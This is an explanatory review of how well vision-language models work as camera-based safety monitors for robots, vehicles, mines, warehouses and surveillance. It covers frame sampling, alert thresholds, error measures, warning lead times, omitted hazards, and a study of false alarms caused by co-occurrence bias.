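# Reliability of Vision-Language Models as Safety Monitors for Robots, Vehicles, Workplaces and Surveillance Cameras

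## What a vision-language safety monitor does and how it can err

A vision-language model (VLM), also called a "multimodal large language model", takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. A monitor watches a physical process without controlling it, such as a robot crossing an office or labourers working around an excavator, and raises an alert when a hazard is present or developing. In a vision-language safety monitor, the VLM receives camera footage and a question about danger in ordinary language, and software determines from the reply whether to raise an alert.

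Companies already sell such monitors for factory inspection and building security, and researchers have run one in a working mine. It is much less clear how far anyone should rely on them. People are left unprotected when a monitor misses hazards, and if it raises too many false alarms, those who have to respond soon stop paying attention.

### From camera to alert

A camera typically delivers 25 or 30 frames a second, but the VLM receives only a few of them, so it misses anything that happens between the sampled frames. One frame per second is a common choice. PPC Land, a trade news site, gives it as the default for Google's Gemini models, and the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), on an open video model, gives the same default with a maximum of 256 frames. Monitors often use far fewer. *MonitorVLM* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for mines that judges three frames taken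 one second apart. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested models for a mobile robot on between 2 and 32 of the latest frames; 32 was the most that all the models could handle without memory problems.

The model then has to convert the frames into tokens, the units it processes (in text, a token is a word or part of one). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design for a widely used family of open models. A vision encoder converts the picture into a grid of features, each a list of numbers describing one small patch. A second component compresses every two-by-two block of features into a single visual token, and the language model processes these visual tokens alongside the words of the question. Compression can leave very few tokens per frame; Google Cloud's *Video understanding*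 lists 70 as one default setting. A worker at the far end of a mine tunnel may take up very little of the frame's token representation, so MonitorVLM crops out the people it finds, enlarges them and pastes them back into the frame.

A still image doesn't show when it was taken, so a model that processes video as separate frames needs the time supplied separately. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that encodes each frame as an independent image and puts a written timestamp before its tokens. MOSS-VL also puts a written time before each frame. In designs like these, the language model receives a sequence of timestamped images and has to infer motion from the differences between them.

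The written instruction, or prompt, comes next. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, asked two open models whether the visible worker was inside an excavator's operating zone, or close enough to it to be struck. The prompt ended with "Answer with exactly one word: HAZARD or SAFE." Farooq and colleagues told their models to act as a robot safety monitor and defined safe, potentially unsafe and unsafe as the three possible answers. They left distances in metres out of the prompt to avoid giving away the answers, since they had used those distances to label the test data. The MonitorVLM prompt is much longer, with a list of 40 mining regulations and an instruction to give a verdict on each.

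A language model produces its answer by computing a probability for every token that could come next. Software can simply take the most probable word, but it can also use the probabilities themselves. Zhou computes a score for each image $x$:

$$S(x) = \log P(\text{HAZARD} \mid x) - \log P(\text{SAFE} \mid x)$$

The monitor raises an alert when $S(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0$, its decision matches the more probable of the two words, which is nearly always the word the model would have written. Raising $\tau$ reduces false alarms but increases missed hazards.

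This last step, from answer to alert, determines what happens to doubtful cases. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) ask yes-or-no questions about surveillance footage and label any other reply "Unclear", which raises no alert. In *MonitorVLM-v2* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the mine monitor, when the probability is spread over several rules, the software instead shows the three most likely rules to a reviewer, who checks alerts before anyone acts on them. The same VLM would miss different hazards under these two policies.

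### Trained detectors and hand-written rules

Automatic hazard detection is older than VLMs. The established method applies hand-written rules to the output of a trained detector, a vision system trained to find a fixed list of objects or events. To protect workers from an excavator, such a system finds the worker and the machine, estimates the distance between them and compares it with a limit. Vehicles use the same method. According to the dashcam maker Motive, quoted in Computer Weekly's report on the company, *Vision 26*, current collision warnings calculate distance, speed and time to impact frame by frame, and go off only once a vehicle is directly in front of the driver.

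According to Zhou, someone has to design each rule, collect and label site images to train each detector, and calibrate each threshold to the camera's position. The detectors are also narrow. They check for helmets well, but as Wu and colleagues point out, detecting a worker, a vehicle and a door does not establish that somebody has broken a procedural rule.

VLMs appeal to builders for three reasons. First, they can detect hazards that nobody listed in advance. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car on fire ahead while the lanes beside it are clear. A check for free space would find no problem, but a VLM can signal that the vehicle should turn round or take another route. Second, a safety officer can write or change a rule in plain language without training a new detector. Third, a VLM can generate an explanation of which rule a worker appears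 to have broken and why.

However, the older method, a detector with a distance rule, outputs a distance that an engineer can check with a tape measure. A VLM's answer of "HAZARD" includes no such number, and a written explanation offers no independent check because it is more text from the same model.

Builders also give up some of these advantages when they need speed. The first MonitorVLM wrote out its reasoning. For MonitorVLM-v2, Wu and colleagues trained the model to return one symbol, standing for one of 35 rules or for no violation. Across four small open models, this cut the time per three-frame segment from 3.8–6.4 seconds to 0.15–0.39 seconds and lowered accuracy by 4.66 percentage points on average. The monitor no longer explains its answers or searches for unlisted hazards. It keeps some flexibility about rules because the training reshuffled the symbols every epoch, which forced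 the model to use the text of the current rule list. In practice, this monitor is somewhere between a trained detector and the general-purpose VLM described in sales literature.

Many systems use both methods in sequence. NVIDIA, whose software many camera systems use, documents two arrangements. In one, a detector proposes alerts and the VLM only verifies them. In the other, the VLM examines the footage continuously in chunks of fixed length, which takes more computing. Verification can remove false alarms, but it cannot catch a hazard that the detector missed, so the first arrangement loses most of the VLM's benefit for unlisted hazards.

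### Uses in four settings

For mobile robots, Farooq and colleagues propose a monitor that receives the robot's recent camera frames, with or without its speed and laser range readings, and warns the motion planner in time to slow or stop. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) on 25 recordings from three robot datasets. The tests ran offline, so no warning changed a robot's motion.

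The product on sale does an easier job, which is site inspection. Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, patrols a site and photographs set points. According to Boston Dynamics' *Product News*, its software then applies ready-made prompts about hazards such as spills and missing fire extinguishers. Since 8 April 2026 this software has run on Google's Gemini models, including Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. Boston Dynamics promises "significantly improved" accuracy on key inspections but publishes no error rates with the promise. Success at inspection is weak evidence for collision warning, because a warning about a pedestrian in the robot's path can't wait a minute, as a report of a puddle usually can.

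In vehicles, the best-documented use is at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Its VLM, trained with Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data, gives the driving system what Waymo calls semantic "hints" in unusual scenes. Strictly speaking, the VLM is therefore part of the driver rather than a monitor. The monitor is a separate validation layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that VLMs are kept away from split-second control because they are too slow and, on their own, lack sufficient spatial awareness. This admission is more credible than most company statements in this field because Waymo has a commercial reason to praise its models.

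The strongest workplace evidence comes from an underground mine where Wu and colleagues ran MonitorVLM-v2 on 10 cameras for four months (published August 2026). The VLM is a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL with 2 billion parameters. A trained detector first checks one frame per second for people and discards frames without any, so a fire in an empty tunnel would go unreported. The VLM then assigns a rule to three frames from a three-second window, and a person confirms every violation before it enters the record.

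The system found 89 confirmed violations in the four months, and the mine's inspectors found 32. The system also found 25 of the inspectors' 32 but missed the other 7. Part of the gap arises because the inspectors covered 18 hours a day and the system covered 24. If violations occur evenly round the clock, inspectors covering all 24 hours at the same rate would have found about 43. The system's advantage would then shrink from 2.8 times to about 2.1 times, which is still large. The number of violations missed by both is unknown.

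NVIDIA's *Alerting Service* offers warehouse operators alerts for blocked paths, spillover and missing protective equipment. It uses a general model, Cosmos Reason 2, that has not been trained for the task. NVIDIA warns that without that training, accuracy depends entirely on the prompt and on settings such as chunk length, frame rate and resolution, and it recommends fine-tuning if accuracy falls short.

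For surveillance cameras, Cavasin and colleagues propose VESSI to filter footage for investigators who have too much to review. It samples one frame per second, prompts a model with a question such as whether the frame shows fighting, and passes flagged frames to a human. The researchers compared four open models of 7 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-VL, on a public collection of 950 crime videos. The most reliable model flagged something in just over 66% of videos and cut review time by more than 85%. The collection has no frame-by-frame labels, so neither figure is a detection rate. But every video belongs to a crime category, so up to a third may have produced no flag, though in some the crime happens out of view.

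The commercial counterpart is Pulsar, a VLM that the security company Ambient.ai put on general sale in November 2025. In its announcement, *Ambient.ai Unveils Pulsar, the first Reasoning Vision-Language Model for Agentic Physical Security* (2025), the company says that Pulsar processes more than 500,000 hours of video a day and that its platform cuts false alarms by "as much as" 95%. Its white paper, *Ambient Pulsar*, claims 81% accuracy on real-world threats. These are the vendor's own figures. The reduction in false alarms also doesn't measure missed hazards, because a system can produce fewer false alarms simply by raising fewer alerts of any kind.

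Published tests therefore cover hardly any commercial products. The detailed results for the mine, the robots and VESSI come from open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, so a buyer cannot use them to predict how Pulsar or the Gemini-based software on Spot will perform.

### Four outcomes and three measures

A monitor's judgment of a scene has one of four outcomes. The counts below are invented and assume a monitor that judges 1,000 short clips, 100 of which contain a hazard.

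| | Hazard present | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 correct alerts | 90 false alarms |
| No alert | 20 missed hazards | 810 correct silences |

Suppose a monitor judges 1,000 scenes, 100 of which contain a real hazard. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real hazards that raise an alert, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of safe scenes that raise no alert, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Precision is the share of alerts that concern a real hazard, here 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half of this monitor's alerts are therefore false despite its high specificity, and its precision falls further as hazards become rarer. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is a poor guide here because this monitor scores 89%, while one that never raised an alert would score 90%.

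The same calculations on real counts can change how a paper's results look. Before MonitorVLM-v2 was deployed, Wu and colleagues tested it on 862 recorded events and reported 547 correct alerts, 185 missed hazards, 75 false alarms and 55 safe events that correctly raised no alert. They report 74.7% recall and 87.9% precision. They do not highlight the specificity, which is only 42% because the monitor raised an alert on 75 of the 130 safe events. Precision looks high because 85% of the test events were violations, a far higher proportion than in an ordinary camera feed.

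Further training on footage from the site raised accuracy from 69.8% to 77.2% before the four-month trial, so specificity may have been higher during the trial. The trial results don't show whether it was. The audit's 89 correct and seven incorrect identifications add up to exactly the 96 confirmed violations, so it seems to cover only real violations. Wu and colleagues do not report how many alerts reviewers rejected.

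### Alerts that count as correct but should not

A monitor may raise a correct alert for the wrong reason. Zhou edited construction photographs into 355 pairs, with the same worker close to an excavator in one picture and far from it in the other. InternVL3.5-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered HAZARD to all 710 pictures. Its recall on the near pictures was therefore 100%, even though its answers did not depend on where the worker stood.

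Zhou distinguishes three possible causes of a false alarm in such a scene. The model may fail to detect the worker or the machine, it may detect both but not the distance between them, or it may encode the distance and still answer from a learned association between excavators, workers and danger. Higher image resolution might help the model detect the worker, but it would not remove the association. An alert can also give the wrong reason. In the mine, MonitorVLM-v2 sometimes reported people working near a conveyor belt as a breach of the fall-protection rule, so a reviewer who trusted that label would look for the wrong danger.

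Bad timing is the other hidden failure. Farooq and colleagues compare lead time, the time between an alert and the harm it warns of, with the time a robot needs to react and brake, plus a margin. If a robot needs two seconds in all, a warning one second before the danger is too late, although a simple count of outcomes would score it as a success. They also set an upper limit on lead time, between one and five seconds above the minimum. If the allowance is three seconds, the limit for this robot is five seconds, so a warning four seconds ahead is actionable and one ten seconds ahead is too early. Without an upper limit, a monitor that warned constantly would get credit for every collision that eventually happened.

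## Specifying the hazards, the warning time and the response

Before testing a monitor, its builder must specify which hazards it covers, which camera shows them, how early an alert has to come and what happens when it does. These decisions depend on one another. For example, whether a four-second warning is useful depends on what the robot does with it. An alert that stops a machine must come seconds ahead and hardly ever be false, while one that adds a line to a supervisor's list can arrive a minute late and be wrong fairly often.

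### Hazards that the camera can show

The word "unsafe" is too vague to test against. Farooq and colleagues had to define it separately for each of their three sets of robot recordings. In the first set, a frame was unsafe if the robot's bumper touched something or a pedestrian came closer than 0.6 m. The distance limit was 0.5 m in the second set and 0.35 m in the third. A frame with a person 0.4 m away was therefore unsafe in the first two sets but only "potentially unsafe" in the third. Since the prompt didn't include these limits, some of the errors in the study may come from differing definitions of "unsafe".

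Workplaces usually have written rules to start from. *LogiScope-VQA* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a test built mainly on surveillance footage from the logistics company Cainiao, defines 20 warehouse hazards, nine of them about forklifts. (This Zhou is not the author of the excavator study.) Many of the definitions contain numbers. For example, a load must not rise above 1.8 m, the forks must travel about 15 cm above the ground, and people on foot must keep 2 m from the front and rear of a working forklift and 1 m from its sides. The rules also require a licensed driver and inspection-approved climbing equipment, but a camera can't show whether a driver has a licence. Somebody has to go through the manual and keep only the conditions that can be checked from footage.

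In the labelling scheme of Zhou and colleagues, annotators could choose "unrecognizable" for most attributes, such as whether a worker wears a helmet. A builder can have a safety officer label an hour of footage from the real camera in the same way. If the officer keeps choosing "unrecognizable" for chin straps, that camera can't support a rule about them.

A model may still fail where a person succeeds. Surveillance pictures tend to be wide-angle, low in resolution and crowded. On questions about fine details of a single object, GPT-5.5 scored 62%, Claude Opus 4.7 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72% (model sizes unpublished, results from September 2026). Students with no logistics training scored 80% and a warehouse safety specialist 97%, so the details were nearly always visible. In the mine trial of Wu and colleagues, accuracy also depended on the view. Their 2-billion-parameter model correctly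 identified all 18 cases of phone use and all 12 missing helmets. Its errors included handrails and railings far from the camera, and vehicles driven with a door open, where it had trouble telling slow movement from idling. It makes sense to approve a model separately for each hazard on each camera.

Listing two hazards separately helps a monitor little if they trigger the same response in the same place. *TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of hazard recognition in homes and other indoor spaces, used a similar rule, merging two descriptions only when they named the same actionable hazard. It combined "wet floor" and "slippery tile" but kept loose cords and electricity near water separate because they call for different remedies.

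### What the alert sets in motion

An alert can inform somebody, slow a machine, stop it or call the police, and the response determines how many errors of each kind a site can tolerate. A monitor that judges one camera once a second makes 28,800 judgements in an eight-hour shift. With 99% specificity and almost no real hazards, it would produce about 288 false alarms, one every 100 seconds. That rate might be tolerable if alerts only marked video for later review. If each alert stopped a production line, the line would hardly run, and keeping false stops to one a shift would require a specificity of about 99.997%. In practice, a single puzzling object sets off a run of alerts, which software can merge into one, so the specificity required per judgement is somewhat lower.

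A robot that slows down unnecessarily loses a few seconds, but stopping can be dangerous, since a forklift that brakes hard may shed its load. A builder can therefore require less evidence for slowing than for stopping. A mistaken call to the police can put an innocent person in front of armed officers, which is a good reason to have a reviewer confirm the alarm first. The delay matters less in this case because the police take minutes to arrive anyway.

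The tolerable rate of missed hazards depends mostly on what else would catch them. A monitor that finds half of the intrusions improves security if a guard still watches the screens as before, but may reduce it if the monitor replaces the guard.

Without adaptation, general-purpose models raise far too many false alarms to trigger automatic stops. In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), a test for household robots, nearly all models reported hazards in more than half of the hazard-free scenes.

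### The required lead time

Of the three parts of the lead time that Farooq and colleagues require (reaction, braking and margin), only the braking time has to be calculated. Under constant braking, a robot with speed $v$ loses $d$ of that speed every second. It stands still after a time $T_{\text{brake}}$ for which $v - d\,T_{\text{brake}} = 0$, so $T_{\text{brake}} = v/d$. The required lead time is then

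$$T_{\text{required}} = T_{\text{reaction}} + \frac{v}{d} + T_{\text{margin}}$$

In an illustrative example, a robot that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 1 / 0.5 = 2 seconds to stop. With 0.5 seconds for reaction and 0.5 seconds of margin, the required lead time is 3 seconds. At 2 m/s, braking takes 4 seconds and the required lead time rises to 5 seconds.

For a fixed obstacle, the formula is stricter than necessary. If the warning comes when this robot is 3 m from a wall, the robot travels 0.5 m while reacting and 1 m while braking, so it stops 1.5 m short of the wall. The full 3 seconds make more sense for a person about to step into the robot's path, because braking doesn't delay the person's arrival.

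The formula has no separate term for the time a VLM takes to answer. A builder has to add that time, plus the wait for the next sampled frame, which is up to a second at one frame per second. Published response times vary widely. *HazardArena* (2026), which used VLMs as safety judges for robot-control models, measured mean times between 1 and 3 seconds for open models. *PaSBench-Video* (2026), a test of warnings from streaming video, found a median of 3.5 seconds for the fastest model it tried. The table adds these times to the example robot's 3 seconds and leaves out the wait for a frame.

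| Model | Source and date | Response time | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models, 0.5–4 billion parameters, one-symbol answers | Wu and colleagues, August 2026 | 0.15–0.39 s | 3.2–3.4 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | *HazardArena*, April 2026 | 1.66 s (mean) | 4.7 s |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | *HazardArena*, April 2026 | 3.04 s (mean) | 6.0 s |
| GPT-5.4 mini, size unpublished | *PaSBench-Video*, June 2026 | 3.5 s (median) | 6.5 s |
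| Qwen3.5, 4 and 9 billion, self-hosted | *PaSBench-Video*, June 2026 | over 100 s | over 103 s |

The last row shows that a small model isn't necessarily fast. Response time here probably depends more on the amount of video, the length of the written answer and the hardware than on model size, so a builder has to measure it on the site's own equipment.

The warning time must also allow for answers that are slower than average. In *PaSBench-Video*, the slowest 5% of answers typically took at least two to five times the median. If that held for GPT-5.4 mini, one answer in twenty would take at least 7 to 17.5 seconds, and the example robot would need 10 to 20 seconds of warning to be safe in nineteen cases out of twenty. Frequent queries are also expensive. *PaSBench-Video* estimates that 28,800 queries a day for one camera would cost more than $2,000 a day with the leading commercial models,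 and up to $12,000 with Claude Opus 4.7.

A few seconds of delay can determine which hazards a monitor can cover. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of household robots, compares delays of 3.10 and 6.25 seconds and argues that the longer one would probably allow the most immediate hazards to cause irreversible harm.

One solution is to have a faster component raise the urgent alerts instead of the slow model. *From 3D Perception to Safety Reasoning* (2026) describes a mine monitor in which fixed rules process each frame in 86 milliseconds and raise the urgent alerts. Every 10 seconds, a language model with 3 billion parameters assesses the wider situation, taking 6.7 seconds. The specification should therefore record which component has to raise the alert for each hazard. The specification also sets the time window in which a later test may count a warning as useful.

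### A closed list or an open question

A monitor can check for hazards on a fixed list or look for anything dangerous in the scene. Checking a list is faster, and the answers are easier to act on. In the mine system, each one-symbol answer maps directly to a rule and a response, but the system would not identify a hazard such as a gas leak if no rule covered it. A list can also help a model recognize the hazards on it. In *SafetyALFRED*, longer prompts with task examples raised one 32-billion-parameter model's hazard recognition from 35.1% to 49.2%.

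Open questions suit places where nobody can list every hazard. Yu and colleagues criticise earlier tests for restricting the types of hazard and include 64 types in their own. But open questions produce free text, which has to be interpreted both in testing and in use. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to grade open answers, and it marked any answer that left out a key point as wrong. A site would need a similar step to decide whether "the area looks congested" should set off a buzzer.

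One might hope that a capable model would mention an unlisted danger anyway. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this directly. The name refers to inattentional blindness, known from an experiment in which about half of the people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Shin gave models the same item under different instructions and checked whether they reported a serious danger that nobody had asked about. For model $m$ and item $i$, the gap is

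$$IG_{m,i} = R^{\text{open}}_{m,i} - R^{\text{task}}_{m,i}$$

where $R$ is 1 if the answer reports the danger and 0 if it doesn't. Only items on which the model reported the danger under the open instruction enter the estimate. An omission therefore can't simply mean that the model was unable to recognise the danger.

The main test used 64 written radiology scenarios, made by combining eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight critical findings, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The focused instruction was to work up the nodule in detail, the strict version was to report only the nodule, and the open version was to report all clinically significant findings. Four models took the full test in June 2026, and three flagship models took 24 of the scenarios.

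Shin also tested the models on 48 pictures, which software made from 12 chest images by placing a translucent disc or a yellow star over the left or right lung. The models either counted pairs of ribs or described everything they saw. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned the critical finding or, in the last two columns, the star. None of the models has a published size.

| Model | Text: open | Text: focused | Text: strict | Star: open | Star: counting ribs |
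|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% | 88% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% | 79% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0–9% | 0–9% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 83–96% | 83–96% | – | – |

The GPT-5 figures rest on only 9 pairs of answers for the focused instruction and 21 for the strict one, because the model often used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned nothing. Claude Opus 4.8 still reported the finding in 96% of cases when the prompt said that doing so would count as failure. A buyer therefore can't tell from a model's age or size whether it will report such a finding.

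The effect was weaker in driving. Shin combined six descriptions of a vehicle ahead with six hazards, such as a child entering the road, to make 36 written scenarios. The first four models still mentioned the other hazard in 58% to 97% of cases when asked for the status of the vehicle ahead. Under the strict instruction, this fell to between 8% and 33%. Shin attributes the weaker effect to the driving hazards being more striking. But the two focused instructions also differed, with one asking for a detailed work-up and the other for a status, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

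When Shin added a single narrow question about the nodule to a neutral request for a report, the share of answers mentioning the critical finding fell from 100% to nearly zero, and the average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. With three questions, the answers grew longer and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding in 88% of them, while the OpenAI models stayed at zero. A monitor that may answer only HAZARD or SAFE, or only with a rule symbol, has even less room to mention anything else.

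One objection is that the models merely followed instructions. Shin replies that the people who missed the gorilla were also following instructions, and that an instruction is how a task narrows attention. The objection is right for the strict instruction, which tells the model to mention nothing else, because a model that leaves other things out has shown only that it followed the instruction.

The focused instruction, by contrast, forbids nothing. Under it the models ranged from 0% to over 80%, so the wording alone didn't force the omission. The dispute hardly matters to a builder, since the danger goes unreported either way. But if obedience is the cause, adding a last line to the prompt that asks for any other danger may be an easy fix. None of Shin's instructions included that combination.

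The study is limited by having one author and mostly medical material. The driving scenarios were text, so no model had to find a hazard in footage, and the star on an X-ray was not a hazard. Two of the 12 chest images were duplicates and two were not X-rays, although leaving these out did not change the direction of any result. The two language models that judged the answers agreed closely, but they read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When judges read whole answers in a re-run three weeks later, the focused rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were about 20% instead of 8% and 9%, so the cut-off may have exaggerated the gap. No retest on newer models seems to have appeared by December 2026.

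Shin's remedy was to add a second model as an outside critic. GPT-4o mini wrote the focused reports and omitted the critical findings in 24 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each report against the original description for omissions and restored all 24. On 24 matched scenarios without a critical finding, it raised three false alerts (12%), none of which invented an acute finding. The original descriptions already stated the critical findings, so the perfect recovery is not very surprising. A critic for camera footage would have the harder task of identifying hazards from the images.

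False alerts also limit how often a site can use a critic. At a 12% false-alert rate, asking an open question once a minute would produce about 58 false alerts in an eight-hour shift, and asking every ten minutes would produce about six. This suggests using a fast closed list for urgent hazards and an occasional open question for everything else.

### A specification for a forklift aisle

In this example, one fixed camera covers a warehouse aisle where forklifts pass people on foot. Zhou and colleagues supply safety distances but no speeds, so the values here are assumptions. A forklift travelling at 2 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² takes 2 seconds to stop. The driver needs 1.5 seconds to react to a buzzer, and a margin of 0.5 seconds brings the required lead time to 4 seconds. Waiting for a frame can add as much as 1 second and the model may take another 2, for a total of up to 7 seconds.

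If a pedestrian walks towards the truck at 1.4 m/s, the two approach each other at 3.4 m/s and cover about 24 m in that time. With the 2 m safety distance added, the camera has to show both clearly when they are 26 m apart.

If someone steps out from between the racks 5 m ahead, the truck comes within 2 m of them in only 1.5 seconds, which is too soon for a buzzer to help. A distance sensor that applied the brake within a tenth of a second would stop the truck in about 2.2 m, so the sensor should handle this hazard.

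The VLM should not control the brake. On questions about the correct operation of equipment, GPT-5.5 scored 81%, Claude Opus 4.7 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 61%. Always giving the most common answer scored 80%.

| Decision | Entry for the aisle |
|---|---|
| Camera | Fixed, with a clear view of people and trucks up to 26 m apart |
| Urgent hazard | Person on foot on course to come within 2 m of the front or rear of a moving forklift, or 1 m of its sides |
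| Slower hazards | Extra rider on a forklift; load above 1.8 m |
| Left to other means | People stepping out from the racks (distance sensor with brake); drivers' licences (paper check) |
| Warning time | 7 seconds before the safety distance is broken, including 2 seconds for the model in 95% of cases |
| Response | Buzzer and light for the driver; message to a supervisor for slower hazards |
| Tolerable errors (assumed) | Four false buzzers a shift; one missed or late warning in ten staged approaches |
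| Open question | Every ten minutes, with answers to a reviewer |
| Failure | A "monitor off" light if the view is blocked or answers stop |

The trucks' speed is as much a part of this specification as the model. Limiting the trucks to 1 m/s would cut the total warning time to 6 seconds and the distance the camera must cover from 26 m to about 16 m.

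## Testing for false alarms and invented hazards

A model can raise a false alarm about a worker and an excavator because it misperceives an object, misjudges a distance, or has learned to associate workers and excavators with danger.

Overall accuracy doesn't show which of these causes is responsible, since all three produce the same wrong answer, and it can hide the problem altogether. ConstructionSite-10k is a public set of 10,013 construction photographs with labels for four safety rules. By Zhou's count, 70 of them show a worker inside an excavator's operating radius, which breaks one of the rules, and 654 show a worker and an excavator without a violation. A monitor that raised an alert whenever both appeared, regardless of where they were, would catch all 70 violations but also raise 654 false alarms, so its specificity on photographs showing both would be zero. Its overall accuracy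 and specificity would still be about 93%, because the other 9,289 photographs don't show a worker and an excavator together.

### The same worker near and far

Zhou's November 2026 study separates the causes by changing one thing at a time. Software made each pair of near and far pictures by cutting a worker out of a ConstructionSite-10k photograph, erasing everyone else and pasting the worker back in two places. Both places were on roughly the same strip of ground, so the worker's height in the picture revealed little about whether the worker was near or far. A third version of each scene had no worker.

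The editing was unreliable. Of the first 500 pairs, only 80 passed a visual check, mostly because the pasted workers were too small to make out. Pasting them in at a larger size rescued another 271. (That makes 351 pairs, although the study reports 355 and doesn't explain the difference.)

Zhou tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and InternVL3.5 with 8 billion. The near picture got the higher hazard score in 79% of pairs with Qwen and 73% with InternVL, compared with about 50% expected if the worker's position made no difference. Position therefore clearly affected the score, but it rarely affected the verdict. Qwen's verdict was HAZARD for 74% of the far pictures, and InternVL's was HAZARD for all of them. Qwen judged both pictures correctly in only 47 pairs, or 13%, while random guessing would average 25%. Even in the quarter of far pictures with the most distant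 workers, Qwen's false-alarm rate was 66%.

Taking the worker out had a much larger effect, at least on Qwen. The table gives the share of pictures for which each model wrote HAZARD. (Qwen's written answers differ slightly from its scores, which is why the far pictures come to 76% here.)

| Scene | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | InternVL3.5, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Worker only, 50 unedited photographs | 2% | 52% |
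| Excavator only, 50 unedited photographs | 34% | 92% |
| Excavator, worker erased, 355 scenes | 11% | 100% |
| Worker far from the excavator, same scenes | 76% | 100% |
| Worker near the excavator, same scenes | 85% | 100% |

Qwen shows co-occurrence bias: it usually raises a false alarm when a worker and an excavator appear together, wherever the worker stands. An excavator alone sometimes triggers one, and a worker alone hardly ever does. For InternVL, an excavator with no worker present is enough. The prompt may be partly responsible for InternVL's false alarms, because it asks about "the visible worker" and so presupposes that there is one. A developer can avoid this by asking whether anybody is in the zone.

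### How a model can register distance and still raise a false alarm

For these scenes, Zhou splits the hazard score $S$, which triggers an alert when it is above zero, into three parts:

$$S = b + \Delta r + \varepsilon$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the worker is near and 0 if far. The offset $b$ is the average score of the far scenes, $\Delta$ is the average increase when the same worker moves into the danger zone, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that varies from picture to picture. The ratio $b/\Delta$ compares the average far-scene score with the effect of the worker's position.

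This example uses two hypothetical models with $\Delta = 1$ and ignores $\varepsilon$. The first has $b = -0.5$, so it scores the far scene −0.5 and the near scene 0.5, and gets both right. The second has $b = 3$, so it scores the far scene 3 and the near scene 4, giving HAZARD probabilities of 95% and 98%. Its score rises by the same amount as the first model's, but it raises an alert for both scenes.

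The real models resemble the second one. For Qwen, $b$ was 0.68 and $\Delta$ was 0.62, a ratio of 1.1. For InternVL, $b$ was 8.03 and $\Delta$ was 1.03, a ratio of 7.8. The scenes without a worker show where the offset comes from. Qwen's average score was −0.79 with the worker erased. Adding a distant worker raised it by 1.48, and moving that worker next to the machine raised it by another 0.62. Adding the worker therefore raised the score 2.4 times as much as moving the worker next to the machine. For InternVL, it raised the score 3.2 times as much, and the score was already 4.77 without any worker.

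Raising the threshold would reduce Qwen's false alarms but make it miss more near scenes. In the second invented model, a threshold of 3.5 would separate the two scenes perfectly, but only because the example leaves out $\varepsilon$, which varies widely in Qwen. If $\varepsilon$ follows a bell curve, Qwen's 26% specificity on far scenes implies a standard deviation of about 1, well above the 0.62 that position contributes. A threshold halfway between the near and far averages would then still give false alarms on about 38% of far scenes and miss about 38% of near ones.

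### How well the diagnosis holds up

To check whether the models register the distance, Zhou trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on their activations, the internal numbers a model computes while producing its answer. Zhou tested the probe only on scenes it had not been trained on. Given a random pair of pictures, one near and one far, the probe ranked them correctly 82% of the time for Qwen and 91% for InternVL. Ranking them by the models' own hazard scores was correct only 68% and 63% of the time. Similar probes on Qwen detected workers and excavators almost perfectly.

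In 154 of Qwen's 263 false alarms, the probes got the worker, the excavator and the distance right. Another 47 came with a wrong distance, 22 came with a missed object, and the remaining 40 fit none of these categories. This is good evidence that habit is the main cause of false alarms on the edited pictures.

Part of the difference between near and far scores may come from how well Qwen detected the worker. When asked directly, it confirmed the worker's presence in only 62% of the pictures, and more often in near ones (69%) than in far ones (55%).

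The other reason is that the distance probe failed on ordinary photographs. Zhou gave Qwen 70 unedited pictures of excavator violations and 70 safe ones, all with both a worker and an excavator. Qwen caught 65 of the violations, a recall of 93%, but cleared only 8 of the safe scenes, a specificity of 11%. (With so few pictures, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 21%.) The probe trained on edited pairs ranked these photographs correctly 52% of the time, barely better than chance. So Qwen clearly raises false alarms on real photographs too, but the finding that it encodes distance may not apply to them. With several workers in view and awkward camera angles, Qwen may also misjudge distances.

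Zhou also tried to remove the habit. Switching off suspect parts of the network did no better than moving the threshold. Pushing Qwen's internal state towards SAFE only when the probe indicated a distant worker did help. On far scenes, this raised specificity from 0.22 to 0.58, while recall fell from 0.86 to 0.78. Raising the threshold until recall fell to 0.78 would have raised specificity to 0.36, so that is the fair baseline for the method.

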